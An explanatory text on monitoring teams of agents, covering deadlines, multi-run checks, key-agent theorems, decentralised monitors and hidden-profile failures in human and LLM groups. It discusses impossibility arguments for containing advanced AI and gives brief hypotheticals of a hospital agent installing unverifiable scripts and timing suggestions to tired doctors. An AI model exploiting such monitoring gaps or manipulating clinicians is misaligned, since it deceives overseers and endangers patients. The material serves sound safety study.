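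The usual way to make a liveness property monitorable is to add a deadline. "The agent answers every request within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because it fails at an identifiable moment. The encyclopedia article *Safety and liveness properties* describes the bad event as reaching a state in which the time limit has passed without an answer. A deadline would also have helped the simulated helicopter pilot that waited indefinitely for its scout's message, because silence past the limit would have been evidence of a failure.

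The new requirement is stricter than the old one, because an answer after 31 minutes satisfies the original wish but sets off the alarm. A shorter deadline produces more of these false alarms but leaves more time to help. The designer can choose the deadline by working backwards from the harm. If a patient can safely wait 60 minutes for a medicine and a technician needs 20 minutes to fetch it by hand, the alarm has to sound within 40 minutes of the request. Different medicines may therefore need different deadlines. The observer also needs a reliable clock and a formula that can refer to it, so Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a timed version of the logic.

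### Comparing several runs

Setting a deadline does not help a monitor check a requirement that concerns more than one run. Suppose the agent's messages to porters must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the agent uses hatch 3 only for patients with a certain infection, a porter can work out who has it from a harmless-looking message such as "Collect from hatch 3". A monitor cannot detect the leak from a single message, because the leak depends on what the agent would have sent for a patient with another diagnosis.

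An observer can test for this by running the agent twice, on cases that are identical except for the diagnosis, and comparing what the porter sees. If the messages differ and the agent doesn't choose hatches at random, the two runs together prove a leak. If the messages match, that is some evidence against a leak but doesn't rule one out, because the agent might still leak some other diagnosis.

*If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) studies a related group of requirements, about what a system is able to do from a given state. For example, a server must not be able to begin by closing a connection if it is also able to begin by receiving a query. A run has only one first event, so one run can never prove a violation. Two runs can, if one begins with a query and the other with a closure. Letting a monitor accumulate evidence across runs extends the range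 of requirements it can check. The paper also gives a method for working out from a formula how many runs the monitor needs.

Observing more runs doesn't always prove a violation. Suppose that after receiving a query, a server must not be able to allocate more memory if it can service the query. In one run, it might receive a query and service it, and in another, receive a query and allocate memory. These runs don't prove that the server broke the rule, because receiving the query may have put it into a different state each time. They would be proof if receiving were deterministic, meaning that it always led to an equivalent state. Achilleos and colleagues argue that many systems are deterministic in at least some of their actions.

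Comparing runs of a task assumes that the teammate starts each run in the same state. This is much more plausible for a program than for a person, because a technician who repeats a task has already learned something from the first attempt. A program that learns on the job may also have changed, so comparing runs is best suited to testing copies of a machine teammate.

### Rice's theorem and advanced AI

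Some writers go further and argue that nobody can fully monitor or contain advanced AI. Their argument draws on computability theory, particularly Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this as a generalisation of Turing's result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop.

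Alfonseca and colleagues, in the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), apply this reasoning to harm. They grant the best case, in which people have managed to write down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The core of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always decides correctly whether running program R on input D will harm humans.
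2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if and only if T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm cannot exist.

Containing a program requires deciding whether it would do harm, so no algorithm can solve the containment problem for every program either.

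The strange program in step 2 matters for real AI systems because an AI agent that can write and run code can run any program, including one that nobody has reviewed. Predicting what the agent will do can therefore require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Longer testing does not solve this, because a program that has behaved well for a year may still be in its harmless first stage. Interaction with others makes prediction even harder. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) cites work by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer cannot always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will obey given rules in all its interactions with robots or people.

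The people who make these arguments are often careful about their scope. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) observes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only for arbitrary programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy list containment among the problems with a proven impossibility result, but mark the result on AI uncontrollability as not rigorous and as holding under "degenerate conditions". They conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than saying that monitoring doesn't work.

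### Judging one run

The procedure in the proof has to give its answer in advance and for every program. An observer that watches the program in step 2 as it runs has an easier task, because it doesn't need to determine whether T will stop. The program attempts its harmful act only if T stops, and the observer can then block the act, provided that the act is visible and on the list of things to block. Bauer and colleagues make the same distinction between checking whether one run is permitted and checking whether all of a system's possible runs are, which is usually far harder. Similarly, the sensor that keeps the arm out of an occupied zone works the same way whatever code is driving the arm.

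The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, even for checks made in advance. It rules out a check that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete for all programs. A hospital could still refuse to run any program that its checker cannot prove harmless. This would be complete, but it would reject many harmless programs. The hospital could also limit the agent to a few approved operations whose effects people understand.

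An observer can prevent harm only if it stops the run in time. An alarm triggered when a robot arm hits someone is sound and complete, but it comes too late to prevent the injury. The observer therefore needs to watch for the arm crossing a line before it reaches anyone. If the arm moves at 2 metres per second, and the sensor and brakes together take 0.4 seconds to stop it, the arm can travel up to 0.8 metres after crossing the line, so the line should be at least that far outside the occupied area. Some alarms will then be false, because the arm would have turned back by itself.

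This works for the arm because its approach is visible and its stopping distance is known. The impossibility argument applies again when the decisive step looks harmless. Suppose the software agent installs a script on the hospital's server that will run next month. An observer deciding whether to allow the installation has to predict what the script will do, and no method of prediction is right about every script. The observer can leave the decision until the script runs only if somebody will be watching then and can still stop it. Otherwise the hospital has to ban all scripts that nobody has been able to verify, including useful ones. Disclosing a patient's record is a different problem, because the harm is obvious at once but nobody can take the information back.

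Harms that nobody can specify are a more basic problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfect set of control strategies for the sake of argument, but real designers don't have one. Suppose the agent finds that doctors approve its suggestions more readily when it sends them at the end of a long shift. It may break no rule, since every message is accurate and a doctor approves every order. A pharmacist who noticed the pattern might well object, but it is hard to write a formula that covers this and similar tricks without also covering ordinary helpfulness. This difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem and would remain even if computers could solve the halting problem.

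In his 2024 paper, Yampolskiy mainly argues that people cannot accurately monitor advanced AI systems to predict certain capabilities before they appear. He bases this on the complexity of the systems and the limits of human understanding, so his argument is not a proof, and imperfect forecasts could still be useful. He also identifies a real gap in monitoring behaviour, since observers see what a system did in a run but not what else it could have done. A designer who leaves an action off the list because the agent seems incapable of it may discover the mistake only when the agent first does it. In the pharmacy, it would be safer to monitor for attempts to change the arm's speed limit, even if the agent has never shown signs of knowing how.

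## Deciding who watches whom

After deciding what to watch for, a designer still has to decide who will watch whom. Kaminka and Tambe studied this problem with their simulated helicopter pilots. They worked out which failures a pilot watching alone can be unable to detect, and proved that, under certain conditions, a team whose members watch one another detects all of them.

All of this concerns one kind of failure, a disagreement in which two members follow different team plans when they should follow the same one.

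### Three helicopters and a way-point

The team has two attackers, a scout and four plans. In Fly, all three travel to a way-point. In Wait, the attackers land there while the scout goes ahead to look for the enemy. In Join, the scout has found the enemy and landed, and the attackers fly forward to meet it. In Halt, headquarters has ordered everyone to land. An onlooker sees only who is flying and who is on the ground:

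| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Fly | Flies |
| Wait | Land | Flies |
| Join | Fly | Lands |
| Halt | Land | Lands |

A pilot knows its own plan but has to infer its teammates'. It compares what it sees with the library of plans and lists every plan that fits. For example, an attacker on the ground could be in Wait or Halt, and a scout in the air could be in Fly or Wait.

In one run, an attacker's sensor failed to register the way-point. The other attacker landed correctly, while the faulty one flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed the problem. People who watched such runs on a screen usually noticed quickly, even if they could not tell what had gone wrong, because two attackers cannot be following the same plan if one lands and the other keeps going.

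Kaminka and Tambe then tested every version of this failure. Each of the three pilots either registers the way-point and switches to Wait, or misses it and stays in Fly, which gives eight cases. The last three columns of the table show how different observers did.

| Case | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Scout | Disagreement? | Attacker 1, optimistic | Attacker 1, pessimistic | Scout, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
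| 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait | No | Quiet | False alarm | Quiet |
| 2 | Fly | Wait | Wait | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | Wait | Fly | Wait | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 4 | Fly | Fly | Wait | Yes | Miss | Alarm | Alarm |
| 5 | Wait | Wait | Fly | Yes | Miss | Alarm | Alarm |
| 6 | Fly | Wait | Fly | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 7 | Wait | Fly | Fly | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 8 | Fly | Fly | Fly | No | Quiet | False alarm | Quiet |

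### Assuming the best and assuming the worst

An observer with several guesses about each teammate's plan needs a way to choose among them. Kaminka and Tambe score each combination of guesses by its coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans in the combination. If all three pilots are in Wait, the coherence is 3/1 = 3. If two are in Wait and one in Halt, it is 3/2, and if all three are in different plans, it is 1.

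An optimistic observer picks the most coherent combination of plans that fits what it sees, so it raises an alarm only when no single plan could explain everybody's behaviour. A pessimistic observer picks the least coherent combination that fits, so it raises an alarm whenever a disagreement is possible.

The optimist never gives a false alarm, provided that its list of guesses for each member always includes the true plan. If all the members are following the same plan, that plan is on every list, so in at least one combination everybody agrees. The optimist picks that combination, or another in which everybody agrees, and raises no alarm.

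The pessimist never misses a disagreement, under the same proviso. If two members are following different plans, the true combination contains at least two plans. The pessimist picks that combination or one with at least as many plans, so it raises an alarm.

Each policy has a drawback, and the eight cases show how large it can be. The optimistic attacker misses two of the six disagreements. In case 4, both attackers have missed the way-point and fly on behind the scout, which has gone ahead to look for the enemy. To attacker 1, this looks like three helicopters still on their way to the way-point. In case 5, the scout has missed the way-point but flies on as it would have anyway, so the attackers on the ground see nothing odd.

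The pessimistic attacker catches all six disagreements, but it also raises an alarm in the two cases without a disagreement. In this scenario, it therefore does no better than an alarm that is always on.

Running both policies together helps a little. If the optimist raises an alarm, there is certainly a disagreement, and if the pessimist stays quiet, there certainly isn't. If the pessimist raises an alarm and the optimist doesn't, the observer can't tell by looking and must check by some other means, such as the radio. Attacker 1 would then have to check four of the eight cases, instead of all eight with the pessimistic policy alone.

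### Why a single viewpoint can fail

A better rule for choosing among the guesses would not eliminate attacker 1's errors. Compare case 1, where everyone is in Wait, with case 5, where the scout has missed the way-point. In both, attacker 1 is in Wait, the other attacker is on the ground and the scout is flying. Attacker 1 has the same information in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same result, which is either a false alarm in case 1 or a miss in case 5. Cases 4 and 8 form another such pair.

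The pharmacy's floor sensor failed for the same reason. More generally, let v(x) be everything an observer sees in situation x, and suppose its verdict depends only on v(x). If x is a failure and y isn't, but v(x) = v(y), the observer must give both the same verdict. It will be wrong about one of them, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

Kaminka and Tambe state their theorem only for observers that choose among guesses by coherence alone and always make the same choice from the same list. But their proof uses two situations that look alike, and its argument applies to any observer facing two such situations.

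The theorem as worded does not cover random choices, but choosing randomly would not help much. Suppose attacker 1 raises an alarm with probability p whenever it sees this scene. It then gives a false alarm in case 1 with probability p and misses the disagreement in case 5 with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Only new information can reduce both. The attacker can get it from the radio, from another viewpoint, or by waiting until the scout does something more revealing, though by then it may be too late.

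The same result holds for teams of programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer that sees only the unlabelled pattern of which steps fed into which others. Suppose one agent writes some code, a second attaches a test report and a third approves it. The pattern is the same whether the report is about the current version of the code or an old one. If only one of the two runs is properly supported by evidence, an observer limited to the pattern cannot be both sound and complete about that support. Counting messages or mapping who talks to whom may still be useful, but it cannot guarantee that somebody did the checking.

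Zhang and colleagues also built an auditor with much more information, including records of the interactions, the remaining work, the agent responsible for each piece and the evidence behind each step. They compared six arrangements, with teams of three agents, in 540 controlled runs and 108 runs with a real language model. In the language model runs, teams scored 0.356 out of 1 on the required work when the auditor held the full record but only observed, and 0.667 when it also sent back diagnoses and vetted the repairs. The best of the four arrangements with less information scored 0.495, so a full record without feedback did worse than the best partial one. This fits the finding that good and bad anaesthesia teams monitored equally often but responded differently.

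The experiment is a weak guide to practice, however. Each arrangement had only 18 runs with the language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards at about half a billion parameters. The agents also chose from a limited set of candidate answers and did no open-ended work.

### Key agents

The last column of the eight cases shows that the scout gets all of them right, although it is as optimistic as attacker 1, because it has a second viewpoint. In case 4 it is in Wait, so it expects the attackers to be on the ground, but it sees them flying. In case 5 it is in Fly, so it expects them to be in the air, but it sees them land. Its optimism also means that it gives no false alarms.

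The second attacker would not have helped with cases 4 and 5, because it sees the same things as the first and misses the same two disagreements.

The scout succeeds because the attackers behave differently in Fly and in Wait. Kaminka and Tambe call such an attacker a key agent for that pair of plans. Let G(B, P) be the set of plans that an observer lists while watching member B carry out plan P. For an attacker, G(attacker, Fly) = {Fly, Join} and G(attacker, Wait) = {Wait, Halt}. Member B is a key agent for plans P and Q if G(B, P) and G(B, Q) have no plan in common, whoever is observing. Watching a key agent carry out one of the two plans lets an observer rule out the other, even if the observer can't tell exactly which plan the agent is following.

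Anyone who knows the roles can list the key agents for each pair of plans:

| Pair of plans | Key agents |
|---|---|
| Fly and Wait | Attackers |
| Fly and Halt | Attackers and scout |
| Fly and Join | Scout |
| Wait and Halt | Scout |
| Wait and Join | Attackers and scout |
| Halt and Join | Attackers |

Kaminka and Tambe list only the attackers for Fly and Halt, but by the roles they describe, the scout differs there too.

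Suppose the scout is in Fly and the attackers are in Join. The scout sees the attackers flying, as they should be in Fly, so it doesn't notice the disagreement. The attackers expect the scout to be on the ground, as it should be in Join, so they notice the disagreement as soon as they see it in the air.

The scout is the key agent here, but it is also the one that fails to notice. A key agent is valuable because others can learn from watching it, which doesn't make it a good observer itself. A designer who gave the scout the best cameras because it is "key" would be equipping the wrong helicopter in this case.

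A member following plan P always notices when a teammate is following a different plan, Q, if that teammate is a key agent for P and Q. The observer lists the plans that could explain the teammate's behaviour. Behaviour in P would put P on that list, but a key agent's lists for P and Q have no plans in common, so P cannot be on the list while the teammate is following Q. Every combination that fits the evidence then has the two members in different plans, so even an optimist has to raise an alarm.

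### When mutual watching misses nothing

Kaminka and Tambe use this rule to prove their main result. Suppose every pair of plans has a key agent and every member watches all the key agents with an optimistic policy. Then, given some further assumptions, somebody raises an alarm if and only if there is a disagreement. The team's monitoring as a whole is sound and complete, although no single member's has to be.

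Soundness follows from the optimism of each member. For completeness, suppose that one member is following plan P and another is following plan Q. There is a key agent for this pair, call it K, and there are three possibilities:

1. K is following P. The member in Q is watching K and notices the disagreement.
2. K is following Q. The member in P notices.
3. K is following some other plan, R. K's behaviour in R must be distinguishable from its behaviour in P, in Q or in both. Otherwise R would be on the observer's list for both P and Q, and these lists have nothing in common. So the member in P or the member in Q notices.

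This also partly answers the Monitoring Selectivity Problem, the question of how much monitoring is enough. A member needs to watch only the key agents and can use the simplest policy, but the monitoring has to be done from several places. A single central observer cannot offer the same guarantee, even with a more complicated method.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and a designer should check each of them.

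**The true plan is always on the observer's list.** This assumption is reasonable for a program with a plan library but doubtful for one that has learned its behaviour. Suppose a pilot has learned to save fuel by landing for a while during Fly. Its teammates would list only Wait and Halt and raise a false alarm. If the pilot instead abandoned the mission and flew home, they might list Fly and miss the failure.

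**Every pair of plans needs a key agent.** Without one, two team members can follow different plans while each believes the other is following the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe think a key agent is usually easy to arrange, because team members tend to have different roles, and different roles tend to look different.

The requirement that every member can see all the key agents is hard to meet in a large or scattered team, and Kaminka and Tambe wanted to relax it.

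**The whole team shares every team plan.** If subteams have their own team plans, some differences between members are intended, and the observer has to know which ones. Kaminka and Tambe call a team without subteam plans "simple" and prove the theorem only for simple teams.

**The third step of the proof assumes that confusion between plans goes both ways.** If an observer could mistake a member's behaviour in P for its behaviour in R, it could also mistake R for P. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) don't state this assumption, but Kaminka and Bowling (2002), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, explicitly add it to the definition of a key agent.

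The symmetry assumption may look like a technicality, but a team can fail without it. Imagine three helicopters, A, B and C, with three plans in which they take turns to hover, fly and land:

| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Hovers | Flies | Lands |
| Q | Lands | Hovers | Flies |
| R | Flies | Lands | Hovers |

Suppose that observers can mistake a hovering helicopter for one that is flying or has landed, but never mistake a flying or landed helicopter for anything else. Every pair of plans has a key agent. For P and Q, for example, it is C, which lands in one and flies in the other. Suppose also that A follows P, B follows Q and C follows R, and that all three hover. Each sees two hovering teammates that could be doing what its own plan requires of them, so none raises an alarm even though all three are following different plans.

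A designer can check most of these conditions before the team starts work. Suppose the pharmacy team has two plans, Routine and Recall, and switches to Recall when a manufacturer withdraws a medicine. The software agent sends orders and the arm fetches boxes in both plans. The only visible difference is that in Recall a technician takes the withdrawn boxes off the shelves. She is therefore the only key agent, and if the software agent has no view of the shelves, it can go on ordering the withdrawn medicine without detecting that she has changed plan. The designer could give the software agent a view of the shelves or require everyone to announce their plan. Kaminka and Bowling point out that any member becomes a key agent by communicating its state, because doing so removes the ambiguity. The designer can require announcements only for pairs of plans that nobody can otherwise tell apart.

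### What mutual watching cannot see

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only disagreements. In case 8, all three pilots miss the way-point and keep flying towards the enemy, like the convoy driving towards the wrong town, so there is no disagreement to find. Similarly, if the scout never identifies the enemy, it keeps searching while the attackers wait on the ground. The team makes no progress, even though its members agree.

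These cases are not rare. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports from the helicopter team and a team of simulated soccer players. By their preliminary count, more than 30% involved a breakdown in the relations between teammates. Monitoring whether teammates agree addresses those failures, but many of the others presumably need a check against the world, such as a deadline for reaching the way-point.

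Teammates can also agree on the team plan while one of them carries out its own part wrongly. In another helicopter run, a pilot failed to process its mission statement and hovered over the base while the others left. All three were in the same team plan, so there was no disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe caught this failure by comparing pilots with the same role, who should be doing similar things. The comparison is not guaranteed to be right, however, because two pilots may differ for a good reason, and somebody has to decide for each task how much difference is too much.

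Some relations require teammates to do different things. In one variation of the attack plan, only one helicopter at a time may leave cover to fire. This reverses the earlier results. An observer never gives a false alarm if it assumes its teammates are in different plans, and never misses a clash if it assumes they are in the same plan. But the theorem about mutual watching doesn't carry over, because a key agent reveals when two members are in different plans but cannot prove that they are in the same one. Kaminka and Tambe left this problem open.

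An alarm also doesn't establish who is right. Kaminka and Tambe's program tries to find the cause by working backwards from plans to beliefs. The attacker whose sensor failed is still in Fly because it believes that it has not reached the way-point, seen the enemy or received an order to halt. It sees the other attacker land and infers that this teammate has just switched to Wait, which a pilot does only when it has detected the way-point. The two sets of beliefs conflict only on whether the team has reached the way-point. The faulty attacker can adopt its teammate's belief and land, or it can raise the matter with the teammate. Adopting the belief is right here, but it would spread the error if the other attacker had detected a way-point that wasn't there.

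An observer can also detect a real disagreement but misdiagnose its cause. In a test based on the lost radio message, the scout moved on to Join while both attackers stayed in Wait. The attackers weren't moving, which fitted both Wait and Halt, and the scout happened to pick Halt. It correctly detected a disagreement, since neither plan is Join, but it concluded that headquarters had ordered the attackers to stop. In fact, they had never heard the scout's call. In these experiments, diagnosis failed whenever the observer had guessed the wrong plan. A team that acts automatically on an alarm should therefore confirm the cause before choosing a remedy.

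### Thousands of teammates

Large teams create two separate difficulties. There is more to compute, and each member can see a smaller part of the team.

The computing problem comes from the number of combinations. An outside observer with two guesses about each pilot has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to consider for three pilots and 2ⁿ for n pilots, which is more than a million for 20 pilots.

Kaminka and Bowling avoid most of this work with a program called YOYO. An optimistic observer only needs to know whether a single plan could explain everybody's behaviour, so YOYO keeps one record for the whole team and represents only the combinations in which the members agree. If none of these fits the observations, the members disagree. Unlike the theorem about simple teams, the program allows for subteams. Its designer supplies a chart of who belongs to which subteam, so that YOYO doesn't mistake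 an intended difference for a failure.

Kaminka and Bowling compared YOYO with the earlier program, which keeps a separate record for each agent. They generated 30 random monitoring problems for each team size, up to 3,000 agents. With 3,000 agents, the earlier program averaged 400 to 650 seconds of processor time in the three settings where behaviour was ambiguous, and YOYO took less than half a second. The difference still matters even though computers are now much faster, because seven minutes is a long time for helicopters to keep flying on different plans.

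In exchange for its speed, YOYO can detect only that a disagreement exists, not which agents are involved or how far it has spread. With 3,000 agents, finding those involved would take a lot of searching. One option would be to run the fast check continuously and start the slower program only after an alarm.

YOYO still needs observations of the agents, which brings up the second difficulty. Kaminka and Tambe's theorem requires every member to watch every key agent. Kaminka and Bowling prove that less will do:

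- For each plan that it might confuse with its own, a member who is not a key agent for that pair watches one member who is.
- All the key agents for a pair of plans watch one another.

The other assumptions stay the same. The reason this works is easy to see with only two plans. Suppose two ordinary members have drifted onto different plans, and each is watching a key agent. If either key agent is on a different plan from its watcher, the watcher notices. Otherwise, the two key agents are on different plans from each other, and they notice because they watch each other. The proof for any number of plans takes several pages.

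In a team of 100 with two plans and 10 key agents, for example, having everyone watch only the key agents would cut the pairings of observer and observed from 9,900 to 990, because each of the 90 others would watch 10 agents and each key agent would watch 9. The new rule cuts the total to 180, of which 90 link each ordinary member to one key agent and 90 link the key agents to one another.

Even an optimistic single observer has to watch every key agent, which in the worst case means the whole team. It can ignore the other agents because their behaviour would fit either plan.

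Some teams still cannot meet the new rule, including Kaminka and Bowling's own simulated soccer players. These players should go to fixed positions and stand still when the referee interrupts play, and play otherwise. Sometimes a player fails to hear the referee and carries on with the wrong plan. Each player behaves differently in the two plans, which makes every player a key agent, so the rule requires all eleven to watch one another. But a player typically sees only two or three teammates at a time. Kaminka and Bowling reconstructed thousands of game situations and found that without communication the guarantee held in only about 5% of them.

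They suspected that a much weaker condition might be enough, in which each key agent watches, or is watched by, just one other key agent. This condition would have covered over 70% of the game situations, but by 2002 they had not proved that it was enough. As worded, it needs at least one addition. Suppose four players form two pairs, and the members of each pair watch only each other. If one pair is playing while the other stands still, nobody sees the disagreement.

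The links have to connect the whole team. If every member is a key agent in both of two plans, that is enough to detect when players are following different ones. Any chain of links between players on different plans must include two neighbours whose plans differ, and whichever of them is watching the other will notice. With eleven players, ten well-chosen links would be enough, compared with 110 if everyone watched everyone. However, the links break as players turn and run, so a designer would have to control where the players look or supplement their eyesight with messages.

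### Dividing a team among observers

So far the observers have been members of the team. Many human-machine teams instead have separate monitoring programs that read the messages between agents, and one program may not be able to keep up with them all. The designer then has to divide the agents among several programs without leaving gaps in coverage.

*Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) provides a method for deciding who watches whom. It starts from a written protocol that specifies which messages the agents may exchange and in what order. In one example, four colleagues are working on a paper. If the results are good by the evening, Alice asks Dave to meet; otherwise, Carol asks Bob. Exactly one of these messages should be sent.

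Suppose each person has a separate monitor, which sees only the messages that person sends or receives. If Alice writes to Dave and Carol also writes to Bob, the team has broken the protocol. Each of the four monitors sees a permitted message, but none sees both messages, so none can detect the violation.

The remedy is to have one monitor cover both messages. It could watch Alice and Carol, for example, while Bob and Dave each keep their own monitor. Pairing Alice with Bob, Dave with Carol or Dave with Bob would work equally well, because each pair includes someone involved in each message.

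The same gap can occur when messages have to come in a certain order. Suppose Alice submits the paper to a conference, perhaps twice, and Carol must wait until after the last submission before telling Dave that the paper is in. Carol's monitor cannot detect whether she has written to Dave too early, because it doesn't observe what Alice sends.

DecAMon searches the protocol for gaps of this kind by looking for two events that have no participant in common and that the protocol either makes mutually exclusive or places one directly after the other. Ferrando and colleagues call such a pair a critical point. For each critical point, the program places one participant from each event under the same monitor. It leaves everyone else separate unless another critical point requires otherwise. Ferrando and colleagues prove that the separate monitors then detect a violation at a critical point if and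 only if a single monitor watching everyone would.

How far a designer can divide the monitoring depends on how the agents' tasks connect. In one tested protocol, Bob takes part in every exchange, so his monitor can check the order of all the messages and each agent can have a separate monitor. In a variant, three separate pairs of agents exchange the messages. No agent is involved in every exchange, so some agents have to share a monitor.

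A team can have many safe divisions. For one protocol with 15 agents, DecAMon found the first in 9 milliseconds and listed all 5,632 in about two minutes. A designer can then choose among them, for instance by picking one with the most groups to spread the monitoring load. Only 64 of the 5,632 divisions had nine or more groups.

The guarantee makes the divided monitors only as good as a central one. If the protocol allows a harmful message, every monitor will let it pass, and if two people settle something by telephone, no monitor will detect it. In its simplest form, the method also treats a message as a single event that both the sender's and the receiver's monitors observe. In many real systems, sending and receiving are separate events, and a message may be late or never arrive. Ferrando and colleagues consider a protocol in which Alice writes to Bob, Bob receives the message, Alice writes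 to Carol and Carol receives hers. They show that Bob's monitor cannot establish by itself that Alice sent the message he received, so all three people have to share one monitor unless the designer is willing to trust the network.

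## Sharing what each observer sees

Having one monitor watch several people closes a gap in coverage, but this is often impossible because the observers are in different rooms or belong to different organisations. They then have to tell one another what they see. This helps a good deal, but it can fail even when every observer is willing to share, sometimes because of how people talk in groups and sometimes because of how messages pass between them.

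### Soccer with and without messages

Kaminka and Tambe measured what communication adds, using two teams of simulated soccer players called ISIS'97 and ISIS'98. Both teams played against the same opponent, and their players could send each other messages in only about half the games. ISIS'97 played about 15 games in each condition and ISIS'98 played 30.

The measure was the average time to agreement, counted from when any player in a sub-team of three picked a new team plan until all three were on the same plan again. Scores could range from 0, for a sub-team that always agreed, to 6,000, for one that disagreed for the whole game, which lasts 6,000 of the simulator's time steps, or ticks.

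| Sub-team | Without messages | With messages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS'97 goalies | 32.80 | 5.79 | 82% |
| ISIS'97 defenders | 57.5 | 6.81 | 88% |
| ISIS'98 goalies | 13.28 | 3.65 | 73% |
| ISIS'98 defenders | 12.99 | 3.98 | 69% |

Messages helped every sub-team, but ISIS'98 coped much better when it had none. Kaminka and Tambe attribute this to its players' better view of the game. A player that can see that the situation has changed will often pick the right plan without a message from a teammate, so a team that observes its surroundings well can partly make up for poor communication.

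The scores support the same conclusion, though less clearly. ISIS'97 lost by an average of 3.38 goals with messages and 4.36 without, and ISIS'98 by 1.53 and 2.13. Without messages, the older team therefore lost by about 1 more goal a game and the newer team by 0.6 more. Only the older team's increase was statistically significant, which Kaminka and Tambe take as support for their explanation. But the two increases are close, and they may not differ significantly from each other even though only one was significant on its own.

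Faster agreement also doesn't always lead to better play. ISIS'97 with messages agreed in about half the time that ISIS'98 needed without them, but it lost by more goals.

### Facts that nobody mentions

The soccer players' designers decided what the players' messages would contain, but people in a discussion have to decide what is worth saying. They tend to leave out facts that only one of them knows.

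In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four that mattered little. B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight that mattered little. In some groups, every member read all of this. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. The group still had all eight between them, so its members could have recovered the full descriptions by talking.

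Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 other groups that reached a decision. In the version where the partial information favoured B, the share of students who preferred A, the right choice, fell from 25% before discussion to 20% afterwards.

Nobody had a reason to hide anything, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. Stasser and Titus explain the result by two biases in what people bring up. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. Second, people argue for the option they already prefer, and in these groups the facts they had read pointed to the wrong one.

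Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave half the members information that favoured B and the other half information that favoured C. These groups chose A slightly less often than the groups that leaned towards B from the start, although the difference could easily be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A despite partial information happened to start with at least two members who favoured him.

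Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The best candidate here is only the one with the most points that other students had rated as good, so a group that chose someone else did not make a factual error, as it would by misreading an instrument. But the same arrangement arises easily in monitoring. Suppose four nurses all know that a patient slept well and has no fever, and each has also noticed a different small change. One has noticed that he is a little confused, another that he has left his lunch, a third that his breathing is slightly fast, and the fourth that he has passed little urine. Each nurse may think the change too trivial to mention, though any of them would worry if they knew about all four.

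According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. If "eight times" compares odds, as such analyses often do, the gap in percentages is smaller than it sounds. For example, the odds would differ by a factor of eight if 80% of the fully informed groups and 33% of the others reached the best decision. Adding people doesn't reliably help, since larger groups tended to talk for longer and to spend more of the time on what everybody already knew.

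Longer meetings alone are therefore a poor remedy. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed what all three members already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they brought up. A chairperson might do better to ask each person what she has seen before anybody proposes a conclusion.

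### Groups of language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on groups of AI agents built on large language models. They used 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote 3, adapted 5 from studies of people, and screened 57 that a model had generated. In one task, four agents choose where to send evacuees. All of them know that the western city has well-stocked hotels and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the northern hill. Only one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to the city, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The hill is the right choice, but it looks like the worse one until the agents combine what they know.

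Across 15 models, groups with the facts scattered among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best groups, built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model working alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better individually did not reliably do better in groups.

In a further experiment on 18 of the tasks, the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message. Groups using GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% correct to 92.6%, and groups using Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts well once they had them, so the groups had gone wrong in sharing them. Adding an agent to summarise the discussion helped much less (24.1% and 71.3% respectively), because the summary could only include facts the agents had already shared.

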